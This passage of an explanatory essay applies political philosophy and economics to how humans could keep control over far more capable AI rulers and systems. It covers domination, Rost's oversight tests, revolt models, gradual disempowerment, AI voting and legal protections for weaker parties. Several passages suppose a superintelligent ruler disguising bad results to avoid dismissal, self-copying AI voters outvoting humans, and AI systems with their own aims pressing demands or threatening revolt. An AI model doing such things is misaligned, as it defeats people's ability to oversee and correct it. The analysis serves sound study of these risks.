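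Niko Kolodny, an American philosopher, argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) and earlier work that the slave's real objection is to being another person's inferior, and that both sides have misidentified it. A slave who knew for certain that his master would never interfere would have no reason to flatter him, but would still be his inferior. In *Replies*, Kolodny says one remedy is to change the social arrangements that give some people more power, authority or unmerited regard than others. That would help much less if the inequality came from the agents' own abilities.

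Kolodny also denies that an equal vote gives anyone control of the state, because each person's share of influence is tiny. If a million other voters each tossed a coin, your vote would decide about one election in 1,250, and far fewer if opinion leaned even slightly one way. But Lovett and Pettit report that he thinks powerful people can avoid subordinating others if they are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power. Pettit thinks such a disposition could never be enough.

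### Whoever can stop a ruler

Simpson argues that freedom as Pettit defines it is impossible for anyone who lives among other people. He imagines a slave with three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. Although all three are kind, the slave does as he likes only with their joint permission and would be wise to stay on good terms with them, so by Pettit's reasoning they dominate him.

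The citizens who are supposed to control the state are in the same position as the masters. If they can act together to overthrow a government, they can also act together against any one person. If they can't, nothing stops the government from dominating everyone. In either case, each citizen depends on other people's decency.

Simpson gives the real-life example of a Dalit, a member of a group that other castes treated as untouchable, drawing water from a village well. Suppose every villager has sincerely rejected the caste system. The man is now safe only because the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit does not accept convictions as a safeguard. Simpson concludes that Pettit's requirement is wrong and that freedom always depends partly on civic virtue.

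Lovett and Pettit reply that people who *could* act together don't necessarily have the power to do so now. They imagine a woman who runs through the same park every evening. Any two of the people living nearby could attack her, but two strangers who both wanted to would not know about each other, and it would be risky to ask around. To act as a team, they would have to know that they shared the wish and have a plan that each knew the other knew. They contrast this with a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all knew that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the others would back him up, so they dominated that customer even if none of them said anything.

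In a healthy democracy, people know that many others will join them in resisting an unconstitutional government. They don't expect others to join them in attacking a random individual, and others would probably condemn anyone who proposed it. Lovett and Pettit admit that the people lack the power to resist where a government intimidates them or they have stopped caring about politics.

This is a good reply for ordinary governments, though it is less reassuring for unpopular minorities than for random individuals. The café, for example, was in a country that held elections. Lovett and Pettit also concede that the slave with three kind masters may have good reason to fear them, since any two could easily act together. They say that he fears future domination rather than present domination, but this distinction would probably matter little to him.

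A wide gap in capability makes Simpson's dilemma much harder to avoid. Protests and strikes can restrain a human government, but restraining a far more capable ruler might take a permanent organisation with formidable weapons and expertise. In the simplest contest formula, a force needs a strength of 900,000 to have a 90% chance of beating a ruler of strength 100,000. If the society has 1,000 people of strength 1, that force is 900 times as strong as all of them together. It would also have leaders and a lasting will of its own, so Lovett and Pettit's point about scattered strangers would not apply.

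Simpson mentions in passing that machines might one day protect people without depending on anyone's will. But somebody would have to design and maintain them, and the ruler might be better at altering them than anyone else.

### Telling when power is misused

People will resist an abuse only if they recognise it. Rost argues that this is a weak point in several rival theories. John Rawls's idea of public reason holds that a government should exercise its power in ways that citizens could accept for reasons available to all of them. Citizens can't accept or reject reasons that they can't follow. Pettit's theory likewise requires citizens to contest what a ruler does, so they have to be able to tell when the ruler is abusing its power.

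Rost imagines a fairly benign superintelligent authority. It tries to do a limited job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, and human institutions have the legal right to suspend or dissolve it. Its mandate expires unless they renew it. The table shows how Rost's six tests apply to existing institutions and to this authority.

| Test | An existing case | Result for the superintelligent authority |
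| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy: can citizens accept its right to rule? | A risk-scoring program advises judges on sentences | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face penalties? | Central bankers testify to legislators and can lose their posts | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators served for six months at most | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
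| Non-domination: can people contest what it does? | Parliament and courts check the European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it do only what lower levels can't? | National parliaments can object to draft EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience: can the wider system survive its failure? | Governments added layers of financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

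The sentencing case shows why Rost separates reasoning that somebody hides from reasoning that people couldn't follow anyway. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program called COMPAS, but not to let it determine a sentence. The developer claimed the program's workings as a trade secret and didn't disclose them. Researchers found that it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Disclosure could solve the problem of hidden reasoning. Rost thinks that a superintelligence would probably reason in ways that people couldn't follow even with full access, but grants that if better tools made its reasoning intelligible, the legitimacy failure would no longer need new theory.

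People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. It takes a while to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633, but only a moment to confirm that 89 and 97 do. If a ruler could give reasons that were this easy to check, citizens might be able to evaluate its decisions without being nearly as clever as the ruler. But few political decisions can be checked this way. For example, no quick calculation can confirm that a tax reform is better than every alternative.

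In Rost's account, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination weaken together because all three depend on people who can judge what the authority does. Suppose that three checks each independently miss a serious abuse 20% of the time. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that the abuse is too subtle for any overseer to understand, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 10.7%. Using ten checks instead of three would reduce this only to about 10%, so spending on the overseers' understanding would do far more good than adding another committee.

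Rost considers the objection that the result is a foregone conclusion, since the tests come from democratic theory and the authority is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but the objection still applies to the test of legitimacy. That test requires people to be able to follow a ruler's reasons, so an authority beyond human understanding is bound to fail it. The finding that separate checks share one weakness is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the definition alone. Rost considers only a single authority, and accepts that several systems with different aims might check one another.

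The limits on the authority's job would be hard to maintain even if it never cheated. Legislators who saw it doing well would have good reason to give it more work, and each new task could have democratic approval. In an emergency it might act outside its mandate, and people would probably forgive it if the action succeeded. Existing safeguards against such expansion are often weak. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU regulation went beyond what the EU needed to do. The rules still allowed the Commission to go ahead. It withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of support among governments.

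### Rule by those who know better

One might ask why citizens should be able to contest the decisions of a ruler that knows much better than they do. The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a class of people with superior knowledge "guardianship", and Plato's philosopher-kings are the classic example. Dahl argued that guardians would need extraordinary knowledge and virtue, and that no identifiable group had ever shown that it had them. Rost points out that a superintelligence might meet the knowledge requirement. That would remove part of Dahl's case, but people would still have to establish that the superintelligence was virtuous, and its intelligence would help it appear virtuous even if it was not.

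Goldstein and Salib use an example with invented numbers to show how harmful a mistake could be. A small group with good morals might seize power and end democracy permanently. If it succeeded, society would achieve 50% of the best possible outcome, but the chance of success is only 20%. Keeping liberal institutions would achieve 45% for certain. If a failed attempt achieves nothing, seizing power has an expected value of only 10%, and it would exceed liberalism's 45% only if the chance of success were above 90%.

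The philosopher David Estlund argues that it is a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that she should be the boss. Your doctor may know exactly what you should eat, but she has no right to lock your fridge. Estlund's objection concerns the right to give orders, so it applies however much the guardians know and even if we trust them.

Experts can still advise, as COMPAS advised the judges in Wisconsin. Goldstein and Salib similarly suggest that an AI system that can reflect on ethics far faster than people do could propose and publicly defend its conclusions, with no special power to impose them. They suspect that it might struggle to persuade anyone, but the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the opposite danger, that people might accept its conclusions whether or not they were sound. Once people can no longer sensibly reject advice, whoever provides it is doing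 more than advising.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more promising defence of able rulers. On his "service" view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. A captain who wants to avoid the rocks has good reason to obey a harbour pilot who knows where they are, even if the pilot never explains her route. Raz also thought that in some matters deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, so even an excellent matchmaker would have no authority over whom you marry.

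On Raz's view, people may obey a ruler whose reasoning they can't follow, as long as they can judge the ruler's results. According to Rost, Raz applied this view only where people could still judge those results independently. The captain can do so because he notices when his ship hits a rock.

### Judging by results

The same idea supports an argument for democracy. Democracy is traditionally defended partly on the grounds that large groups of voters pool their knowledge well, but Goldstein and Salib accept that this argument may weaken as technology improves individual predictions. They put more weight on error correction, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Democracies can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and losers accept defeat because they expect another chance. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote against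 whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best.

Error correction is a serious answer to the problem of rulers that nobody can understand. Voters can tell that they are hungry, that prices have doubled or that their children are dying in a war without understanding their rulers' decisions. Error correction should therefore work best against large, obvious failures, provided that voters can tell who caused them.

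Other results reach voters only through statistics, experts and the news. Suppose that a good ruler produces good results in 70% of years and a bad one in 50%, and that voters dismiss a ruler after any year that looks bad. After three years, 34% of good rulers would still be in office, but only 12.5% of bad ones. If the bad ruler can make half of its bad years look good, however, it appears to succeed in 75% of years and its chance of lasting three years rises to 42%, so the same sensible voting rule now favours the bad ruler.

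Independent statisticians, auditors and journalists are the usual remedy. Rost worries that a far more capable ruler could anticipate what they measured and adjust the figures without improving what the figures were supposed to track. People also need good measures to judge the ruler, but the ruler might be the only agent able to tell whether a measure was still good.

Rost may exaggerate how general this difficulty is. People don't need a superintelligence to tell them whether they can afford food, or whether their neighbours have disappeared. But they may overlook slow harms, and they find it difficult to judge how much better life would have been under another ruler. People whose incomes rose by 2% a year might be content, even if a ruler who kept less for itself could have given them 6%.

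Voters also need a credible alternative to the ruler. Its presence limits what the ruler can take, even if voters never choose it. Suppose that the ruler could provide citizens with benefits worth 100 a year, while the best available alternative could provide 40. If voters lost nothing by the change itself, sensible ones would still keep the present ruler as long as it gave them more than 40, so it could use almost 60 for its own purposes. This would be true even if voters could see exactly what the ruler was doing and every vote was counted correctly. Similarly, a rival seller whose costs are far above the leader's gives customers little protection.

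Goldstein and Salib argue that error correction will become more valuable in the far future, because people will be less certain which policies work and mistakes might last longer, for instance under dictators with very long lives. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that people will be able to remove a bad ruler. A legal right to dismiss a ruler does little if the ruler can ignore the dismissal. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days, when it was over. He was one man among many citizens who expected him to leave and could have made his life unpleasant if he had stayed.

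Removing a ruler can also become impractical even if the ruler never refuses to go. If people stopped doing the work of government and their ability to manage without the ruler declined by 5% a year, the alternative worth 40 would be worth only about 24 after a decade. The ruler could then keep 76 instead of 60 without becoming more capable. People could slow this decline by continuing to run some services themselves, as airline pilots practise flying by hand, but they would get worse services while they practised.

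## Elections when rulers no longer need the ruled

Cincinnatus gave up power among citizens who could have resisted him if he had kept it. Some social scientists similarly argue that ordinary people can vote because rulers needed their work, taxes and military service, or feared that they would revolt. If that leverage disappeared, elections might not last.

The best-known version of this theory comes from *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. They try to explain why Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when it could expect new voters to tax it. Taxes did rise, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson think the elite gave way because it feared a revolution, in which it would have lost far more.

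### When a revolt is worth the risk

The model in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) has a rich elite, which gets a share θ of all income, and poor citizens, who divide the remaining 1 − θ. If the citizens revolt, they win and take everything, but the fighting permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, so they divide 1 − μ. The same number of citizens share the income either way. Each of them therefore gains by revolting if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, or

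θ > μ.

(In the 2000 article, μ is instead the share that survives a revolt.) If the elite gets 60% of income and a revolt would destroy 40%, revolting would raise the citizens' income from 40% to 60% of the original total.

In the book every revolt succeeds. A gap in force changes this, so suppose instead that a revolt succeeds with probability p and that failed rebels end up with nothing. Revolting then pays if

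p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

The table keeps μ at 0.4.

| Elite's share of income, θ | Chance of success, p | Citizens' expected share if they revolt | Their share if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.2% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 1% |

When the elite has 60% of income, the threat of revolt is real only if p, the chance of success, is above two-thirds, so it is real at p = 1 and gone at p = 0.5. Citizens who have only 1% of income have so little to lose that a 2% chance of success is enough, but the elite could prevent a revolt by giving them another 0.2% of income. The threat of revolt can never win citizens more than a share p(1 − μ), so a much stronger elite can keep the peace by giving up very little, however unequal the society is. That might not leave citizens poor, because if the economy had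 grown a hundredfold, 1.2% of it would be more than its entire previous output.

The model treats the poor as a single player. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that a group may not do what would benefit it as a whole, because each member may prefer to let others take the risk. In the 2000 article, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that successful rebels can exclude anyone who stayed at home from the gains. Rebels might be able to do this with seized land, but it is hard to see how they could do it with the vote, which people get whether or not they rioted.

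### Why the elite doesn't simply pay

An elite that fears a revolt could raise taxes on itself and give the money to the poor. But a war or a bad harvest may give citizens only a brief chance to organise, and once that chance has passed the elite has no reason to keep paying. Citizens can foresee this, and no court can hold the elite to its promise. Acemoglu and Robinson compare the problem to that of a trader who delivers goods before the customer pays. The trader can ask for a postdated cheque, which lets him decide whether the payment goes through when it is due. The vote similarly lets the people who benefit from the taxes set them.

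Suppose, for illustration, that citizens get 40% of income without any transfers, 60% for ever if they revolt, and 65% in years when the elite pays the highest transfer it can. Let q be the chance that any future year gives them an opening to revolt, and δ their discount factor. If the elite pays only in those years, starting now, the transfers are worth a fraction

1 − δ(1 − q)

of what they would be worth if they came every year. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the fraction is 0.19. The citizens can then expect an average of about 45%, counting later years for less, so they revolt. With q = 0.9 they can expect nearly 63%, so they accept the transfers. The vote would give them 65% every year, which is enough in both cases.

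The elite therefore gives people money when the threat of revolt is frequent, and the vote when it is only occasional. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, created a welfare state. Acemoglu (2019), in the lecture *Institutional Change and Democratization*, adds that fear of a later revolt can make the elite keep some of its promises in quiet years, though not always enough of them. For some values of μ, the elite extends the vote only some of the time, so revolutions occasionally happen.

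In this theory, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat that won it. The 2000 article assumes that the elite can't take the vote back. The book drops that assumption and allows for coups, which are tempting when the elite loses a lot under democracy and would lose little by staging a coup. So people who lose their leverage can keep the vote only while anyone who took it from them would lose a lot by doing so.

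### What the riots of 1830 did

In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks and broke the threshing machines that took away their winter work. People called these the Swing riots, after Captain Swing, an invented name that appeared on threatening letters. The riots happened between the elections of 1830 and 1831, shortly before Parliament passed the Reform Act of 1832.

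In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used this timing to test whether fear leads to reform. They counted the riots within 10 km of each of 244 English constituencies and related the count to the share of seats that pro-reform politicians won there in 1831. Only about 344,000 people could vote, so the study measures how people who already had political power reacted to nearby violence. Aidt and Franck found that first-hand experience of the riots led voters to support reformers.

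Rioters don't choose places at random, and some of these constituencies may have had other reasons to want reform. In a separate study of the Act, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck found that it had some popular support, so fear was probably not the only motive. The Act also gave the vote mainly to middle-class householders, not to the labourers who had rioted. In the model of 2000, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority can't reassure them about future taxes. The events of 1832 therefore fit the general idea that fear produces concessions better than they fit the model, although the 2006 book adds a middle class and allows for partial democracy.

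In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021) think the propertied classes were willing to have a more powerful state only once they could control it, and that reform helped give them that control. The Whig government first gave Parliament more control over public money, then reformed elections to make it more independent of the Crown, and almost immediately afterwards invested heavily in police. On this reading, the propertied classes' leverage came more from their ability to refuse the state money than from rioters' ability to burn hayricks.

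A single reform can't show which kind of leverage matters most. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues summarise research on England's 1832 reform, nineteenth-century Europe and Africa, and conclude that credible threats of revolution have systematically led to reform. This wider evidence makes it less likely that the English result was a coincidence.

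### Governments that live on oil

If rulers share power because they need taxes, rulers with another source of money should share less power. Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it lives mainly on income from outside its economy, such as oil sold abroad. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He suggested that oil revenue lets rulers keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less of a say, and that it also pays for security forces.

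Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can't separate the effect of oil from everything else that distinguishes, say, Saudi Arabia from Denmark. They followed the same countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources. In many of their tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

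In 2014, Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely, but only since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. A cutoff date chosen after seeing earlier results provides weaker evidence than one predicted in advance, but this date has a good rationale, because oil doesn't free a government from depending on its people if someone else collects the money.

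### The argument that AI will have the same effect

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could make many governments resemble rentier states. Elections are only one reason governments serve their people. Governments also need educated workers to compete with other countries, motivated soldiers to defend them, taxpayers who mostly pay without being forced, and officials who can use their judgement. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the profits of those systems. A government that neglected its schools or ignored what people wanted would then lose very little.

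This could happen without anyone planning it. Each government would automate because machines are cheaper and more predictable than officials, and because rival states that automated would become stronger. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was, while police who could predict protests would stop them before they put pressure on anyone.

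The obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing out the money, might make things worse. People who live on government payments no longer fund the government. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it would then have economic leverage over its citizens instead of the reverse.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison with rentier states, and urges governments to start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. Its claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs, housing and health care. The Gulf states are better evidence that a government can treat its citizens generously without letting them choose it.

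### The reply from selectorate theory and Norway

Goldstein and Salib think this argument is wrong about why elected leaders serve the public. They rely on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash, or public goods, such as roads, which everybody can use.

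Suppose a leader of 1,000 people has 100 units to spend, and spending them on public goods would give each person a benefit worth 0.5 units. If he needs only ten supporters, he can give them 10 units each and ignore everyone else. If he needs 501 voters, he can give each of them only about 0.2 units, so he does better to spend the money on public goods. This is true whether the 100 units come from wages, oil or AI. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a leader who has to win elections would keep serving the public even if most people contributed nothing. They add that liberal societies have long kept tax rates high for their top earners.

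They also argue that a country living on AI taxes would not be a rentier state. The economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped define the term, required that the money come from abroad and that only a few people be needed to collect it. AI taxes would come from citizens who own the systems and could refuse to pay or shut down production, as workers can strike. But the foreign origin of the money is probably the less important half of Beblawi's definition. A government that needs only a few people can neglect the rest wherever its money comes from, so the strength of this argument depends on how many citizens own the AI.

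Their example of a country that has stayed responsive despite its oil is Norway, where the state largely controls the oil industry but needs voters' consent and private companies' help to run it. Norway had been a democracy for decades before anyone found its large oil fields in 1969, so it shows that an established democracy can survive a windfall. That is the relevant case for most countries that now lead in AI. But Norwegians still pay substantial taxes on their wages and staff the army, police and ministries, so they never lost the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

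### Who owns the machines and who commands the force

Goldstein and Salib criticize Kulveit and colleagues, with some justification, for saying little about who would own the AI. They distinguish four cases, which differ in who could cut off the government's money.

| Who owns the AI that does most of the work | Who could cut off the government's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| The government | Almost nobody |
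| A few competing companies | Their owners |
| A large number of citizens | Those citizens, if they act together |
| The AI systems themselves | The AI systems |

Ordinary people keep something like the leverage of today's taxpayers only if they own the AI. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, which would make this more likely. But redistribution has to come first, so people's votes must still count while few people own the AI.

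Even wide ownership protects people less than their own work does. Acemoglu and Robinson note that skills and knowledge may be harder to expropriate than other assets. Arresting a striking engineer doesn't give a government her next design, but seizing a data centre may give it everything the centre can produce. An owners' strike therefore works only if the government can't take the machines, so Goldstein and Salib are too quick to say that it makes little difference whether the government taxes capital or labour.

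Selectorate theory has a similar gap. The leader who needs 501 voters would much rather need ten. He could give ten supporters 0.5 each, which is what the roads were worth to them, and keep 95 units for himself. He therefore has a strong reason to abolish elections, and nothing in the example stops him. At present, soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens might refuse to go along with it, so the possibility of replacing soldiers with obedient machines matters a great deal. Goldstein and Salib show that working elections make leaders serve the public, whoever pays the taxes, but not that elections would keep working if nobody could defend them.

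They consider a future in which revolution is impossible but doubt that it will come. One reason is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that new technology may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to buy. Leaders would then have more to fear from citizens. But in the model of revolt, such a weapon mainly raises μ, the share of the economy that a revolt destroys. Acemoglu and Robinson imagine citizens who demand all the elite's money and threaten to blow up the world, themselves included, if they don't get it. The elite can safely refuse, since the citizens would rather have nothing than die. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would make the world more dangerous and give governments an excuse for more surveillance, but they would do little to help citizens bargain for public goods such as schools.

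Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI systems with goals of their own might make demands on leaders, including for a share of the wealth. These demands could limit what a leader did, but they would help humans only if the systems bargained on humans' behalf.

Kulveit and colleagues also have to assume that institutions decay once the leverage behind them is gone. Nobody has tested this directly, because no government has ever been able to do without its people. Europe's constitutional monarchs are one suggestive case. Several royal families have kept their thrones for generations after losing any means of defending them, mostly because the public is content to have them. But they have lost their political power, and Kulveit and colleagues expect roughly the same for voters, who would keep the vote but lose their influence over government.

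I think a change in who pays the taxes is much less dangerous than a change in who commands the force. A government that taxed AI but relied on human soldiers and officials would probably resemble Norway, whereas one with an obedient machine army could ignore an election even if every citizen still paid income tax.

### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), argues that keeping the state weak would not protect freedom either. People are free only where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. If the state becomes far more powerful than society, the result is a "despotic Leviathan", and if the state is too weak, an "absent" one. Free societies lie in a narrow corridor between the two.

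The book's framework emphasizes relative strength. In the simplest contest formula, if a state and its people both became 100 times stronger, the state would be no more likely to defeat them. Britain in the 1830s, as Cox and colleagues describe it, followed this pattern, since the police grew at almost the same time as Parliament's control over the government.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI as capable as human experts could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments could use it to watch and control people more closely than ever before. If it spread quickly to companies and private groups, they might become so capable that the government would lose both its power to make them obey and its legitimacy. Bullock and colleagues examine these dangers in individual officials' decisions, the organisation of agencies,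 and the elections and other channels through which citizens influence government.

A remedy for one of these two dangers can worsen the other. Giving every citizen a powerful AI system would help people resist the government, but it would also help a criminal gang resist the courts. Reserving the best systems for the government would help the courts control gangs, but it would leave citizens less able to resist the government.

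There may be some time to adjust, because organisations are often slow to turn a new capability into power. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tried out a system for detecting fraud. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

### When voters can be copied

Society controls the state partly by counting votes, which works only if nobody can produce voters at will. Goldstein and Salib think giving AI systems the vote would be a serious problem for democracy. Raising a human voter is expensive, and parents have little control over their children's detailed political opinions. An AI system would be cheap to copy, and its maker could adjust its preferences.

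If 1,000 AI voters doubled every month, they would outnumber 100 million human voters in 17 months. They could do damage even without interests of their own. If it cost $10 to run an AI voter through an election, anyone with a little over $1 billion, less than the price of many large data centres, could outvote 100 million people. In the selectorate example, a leader could create 1,001 voters who supported him and wanted nothing in return. They would outnumber the 1,000 humans, so he would have no reason to build any roads.

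Goldstein and Salib suggest that an AI system designed to do what a particular person wants might not get a vote, because its vote would only duplicate that person's. For systems with preferences of their own, they consider weighted votes, entrenched rights and limits on copying. All of these require some way of counting the systems, which would be hard if a system could copy itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine self-copying persons, one of whom could become a thousand voters on the morning of an election and a single voter again by the evening.

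Refusing the vote to every AI system would avoid the counting problem. But if AI systems with aims of their own did most of the work and most of the fighting, they would have the leverage that the disenfranchised poor had in the nineteenth century, and far more of it. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, humans might have to give these systems the vote to avoid a revolt, whether or not the systems had a moral claim to vote. A rule that excluded them, or limited their share of the votes, would last only as long as humans could enforce it or the systems chose to accept it.

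## Legal protections for weaker parties and their record

Liberal states have long regulated relations between very unequal parties. For example, the law protects children and adults under court-ordered guardianship from the people who manage their money, even though children and some of these adults can't vote. Liberal states refuse to enforce some harsh contracts, break up some dominant firms, require certain people to act in others' interests, let workers bargain together, and make binding promises to peoples they have conquered.

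### Duties to act for someone else

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act for another person's benefit, such as a trustee, a lawyer or a company director. The duty of loyalty forbids fiduciaries to profit from their position, or to act where their own interests conflict with the other person's, unless that person knowingly agrees. A trustee who sells the trust's house to himself breaches this duty. The duty of care requires fiduciaries to be as diligent and skilful as a prudent person would be in the same role, so a trustee who forgets to insure the house breaches it.

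Courts have strictly enforced the duty of loyalty. In a 1726 English case, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not otherwise have got the lease.

The rule against trustees profiting makes sense when one side understands far more than the other, even if it looks harsh. A judge can find out whether a trustee profited from a deal by tracing the money, but would have to understand the deal about as well as the trustee did to decide whether it was good for the child. Tracing the money isn't enough to enforce the duty of care, because the judge must compare what the trustee did with what a competent person would have done. The duty of loyalty is therefore probably easier to enforce than the duty of care when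 the gap in ability is wide, as long as the abler party can't hide its gains.

Guardianship is the main legal form of the paternalism that Wikler discussed. A state court gives a person or organisation authority to decide in the best interests of an adult who can't make informed decisions. *Elder Abuse* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that state and local courts are responsible for supervising guardians and the federal government does not regulate them.

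Nobody knows how well guardianship protects vulnerable adults. In *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) estimate that about 1.3 million adult guardianship cases are under court review in the United States, but they could not find out how many involve abuse. An earlier GAO investigation looked at 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million, according to FEDweek's *Retirement & Financial Planning Report*. The average of $270,000 a case shows how much damage a bad guardian can do, but 20 cases of known abuse can't show how common it is.

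Unlike most court cases, a guardianship case continues after the judge's decision to appoint a guardian. Courts learn about abuse mainly from guardians' own accounts, complaints, social services and official visitors. Teaster and colleagues found gaps in all of these. Some guardians don't file accounts, and courts don't fully review all the accounts they receive. Most states have no formal process for complaints, and most places have no visitors. None of the state experts the researchers interviewed could collect figures on confirmed abuse. The person under guardianship may have lost many civil rights and may be unable to complain.

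These courts have more than enough power to dismiss a guardian or take back stolen money, but they lack information. Suppose a guardian can steal $100,000, and if caught must repay it and lose another $60,000. Leaving aside prison and conscience, theft pays on average unless the court catches more than 62.5% of thieves. A court that doesn't read the accounts is unlikely to catch that many.

Even weak supervision may help. In a review of press reports, Teaster and colleagues found that financial exploitation was more likely to involve powers of attorney, which people can usually grant without a court, and relatives or caregivers who were not guardians. But journalists don't choose stories at random, so press reports are a poor way to compare rates of abuse.

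### Letting workers combine

Unlike fiduciary law, which requires the abler party to put its own interests aside, labour law lets employers and workers pursue their own interests but increases how much labour workers can withhold. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers in the United States the right to form unions. In the Act's opening findings, printed in the United States Code's *National Labor Relations* (2010), Congress cited the "inequality of bargaining power" between workers and employers organised as corporations, and blamed strikes and unrest on employers who refuse to bargain collectively. Because Congress was relying on its constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce, it presented protecting workers partly as a way to keep goods moving.

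Workers can choose a union by majority vote. Their employer must then bargain with it in good faith, though neither side has to agree to anything. Employers may not dismiss people for organising. Earlier labour boards had no power to enforce such rules, according to Milestone Documents' *National Labor Relations Act*. The new National Labor Relations Board could order an employer to take back a dismissed worker and could ask a federal appeals court to enforce the order.

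Under Nash's bargaining rule, which here splits the gain from an agreement equally, workers can earn more by bargaining together. Suppose that ten workers together produce $1,000 an hour for their employer, and each could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. If one leaves, the others cover some of the work and the employer loses only $40 an hour. An agreement with one worker adds $20 an hour, so the worker's wage is $30. If all ten can leave together, an agreement with the group adds $800 an hour, and each worker's wage is $60.

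| What the employer can do without the workers | Wage if each bargains alone | Wage if all ten bargain together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $30 | $60 |
| Rent a machine for $30 an hour to replace each worker | $25 | $25 |

In the second row, the employer loses at most $30 for each worker who leaves, however many leave at once, so the union adds no bargaining power. The right to combine is valuable only if replacing a whole group is harder, per member, than replacing its members one at a time.

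American unions seem to have helped people with little bargaining power a great deal. Few surveys before 1973 recorded who belonged to a union, which made it hard to tell whether unions reduced inequality or just happened to be strong when inequality was low. For *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century*, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) collected survey data on about 980,000 people, mostly from Gallup polls going back to 1936. When union membership peaked at mid-century, union households were much less educated than other households and more likely to be non-white. Their incomes were roughly 11% to 22% (10 to 20 log points) higher than those of comparable households, and the advantage stayed in that range as membership rose and fell.

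To test whether unions caused the fall in inequality, Farber and colleagues used two outside boosts to union membership, the legalisation of 1935 and the policies of the National War Labor Board during the Second World War. If inequality fell most where these boosts were largest, a nationwide trend is a less likely explanation. They conclude that unions account for a significant share of the steep fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. But war production alone might have narrowed pay differences in the same places. The history website Bunk mentions two other explanations, the spread of education and the effect of the war on returns to capital. Farber and colleagues got similar answers from several methods, though, so these explanations probably don't account for the whole fall.

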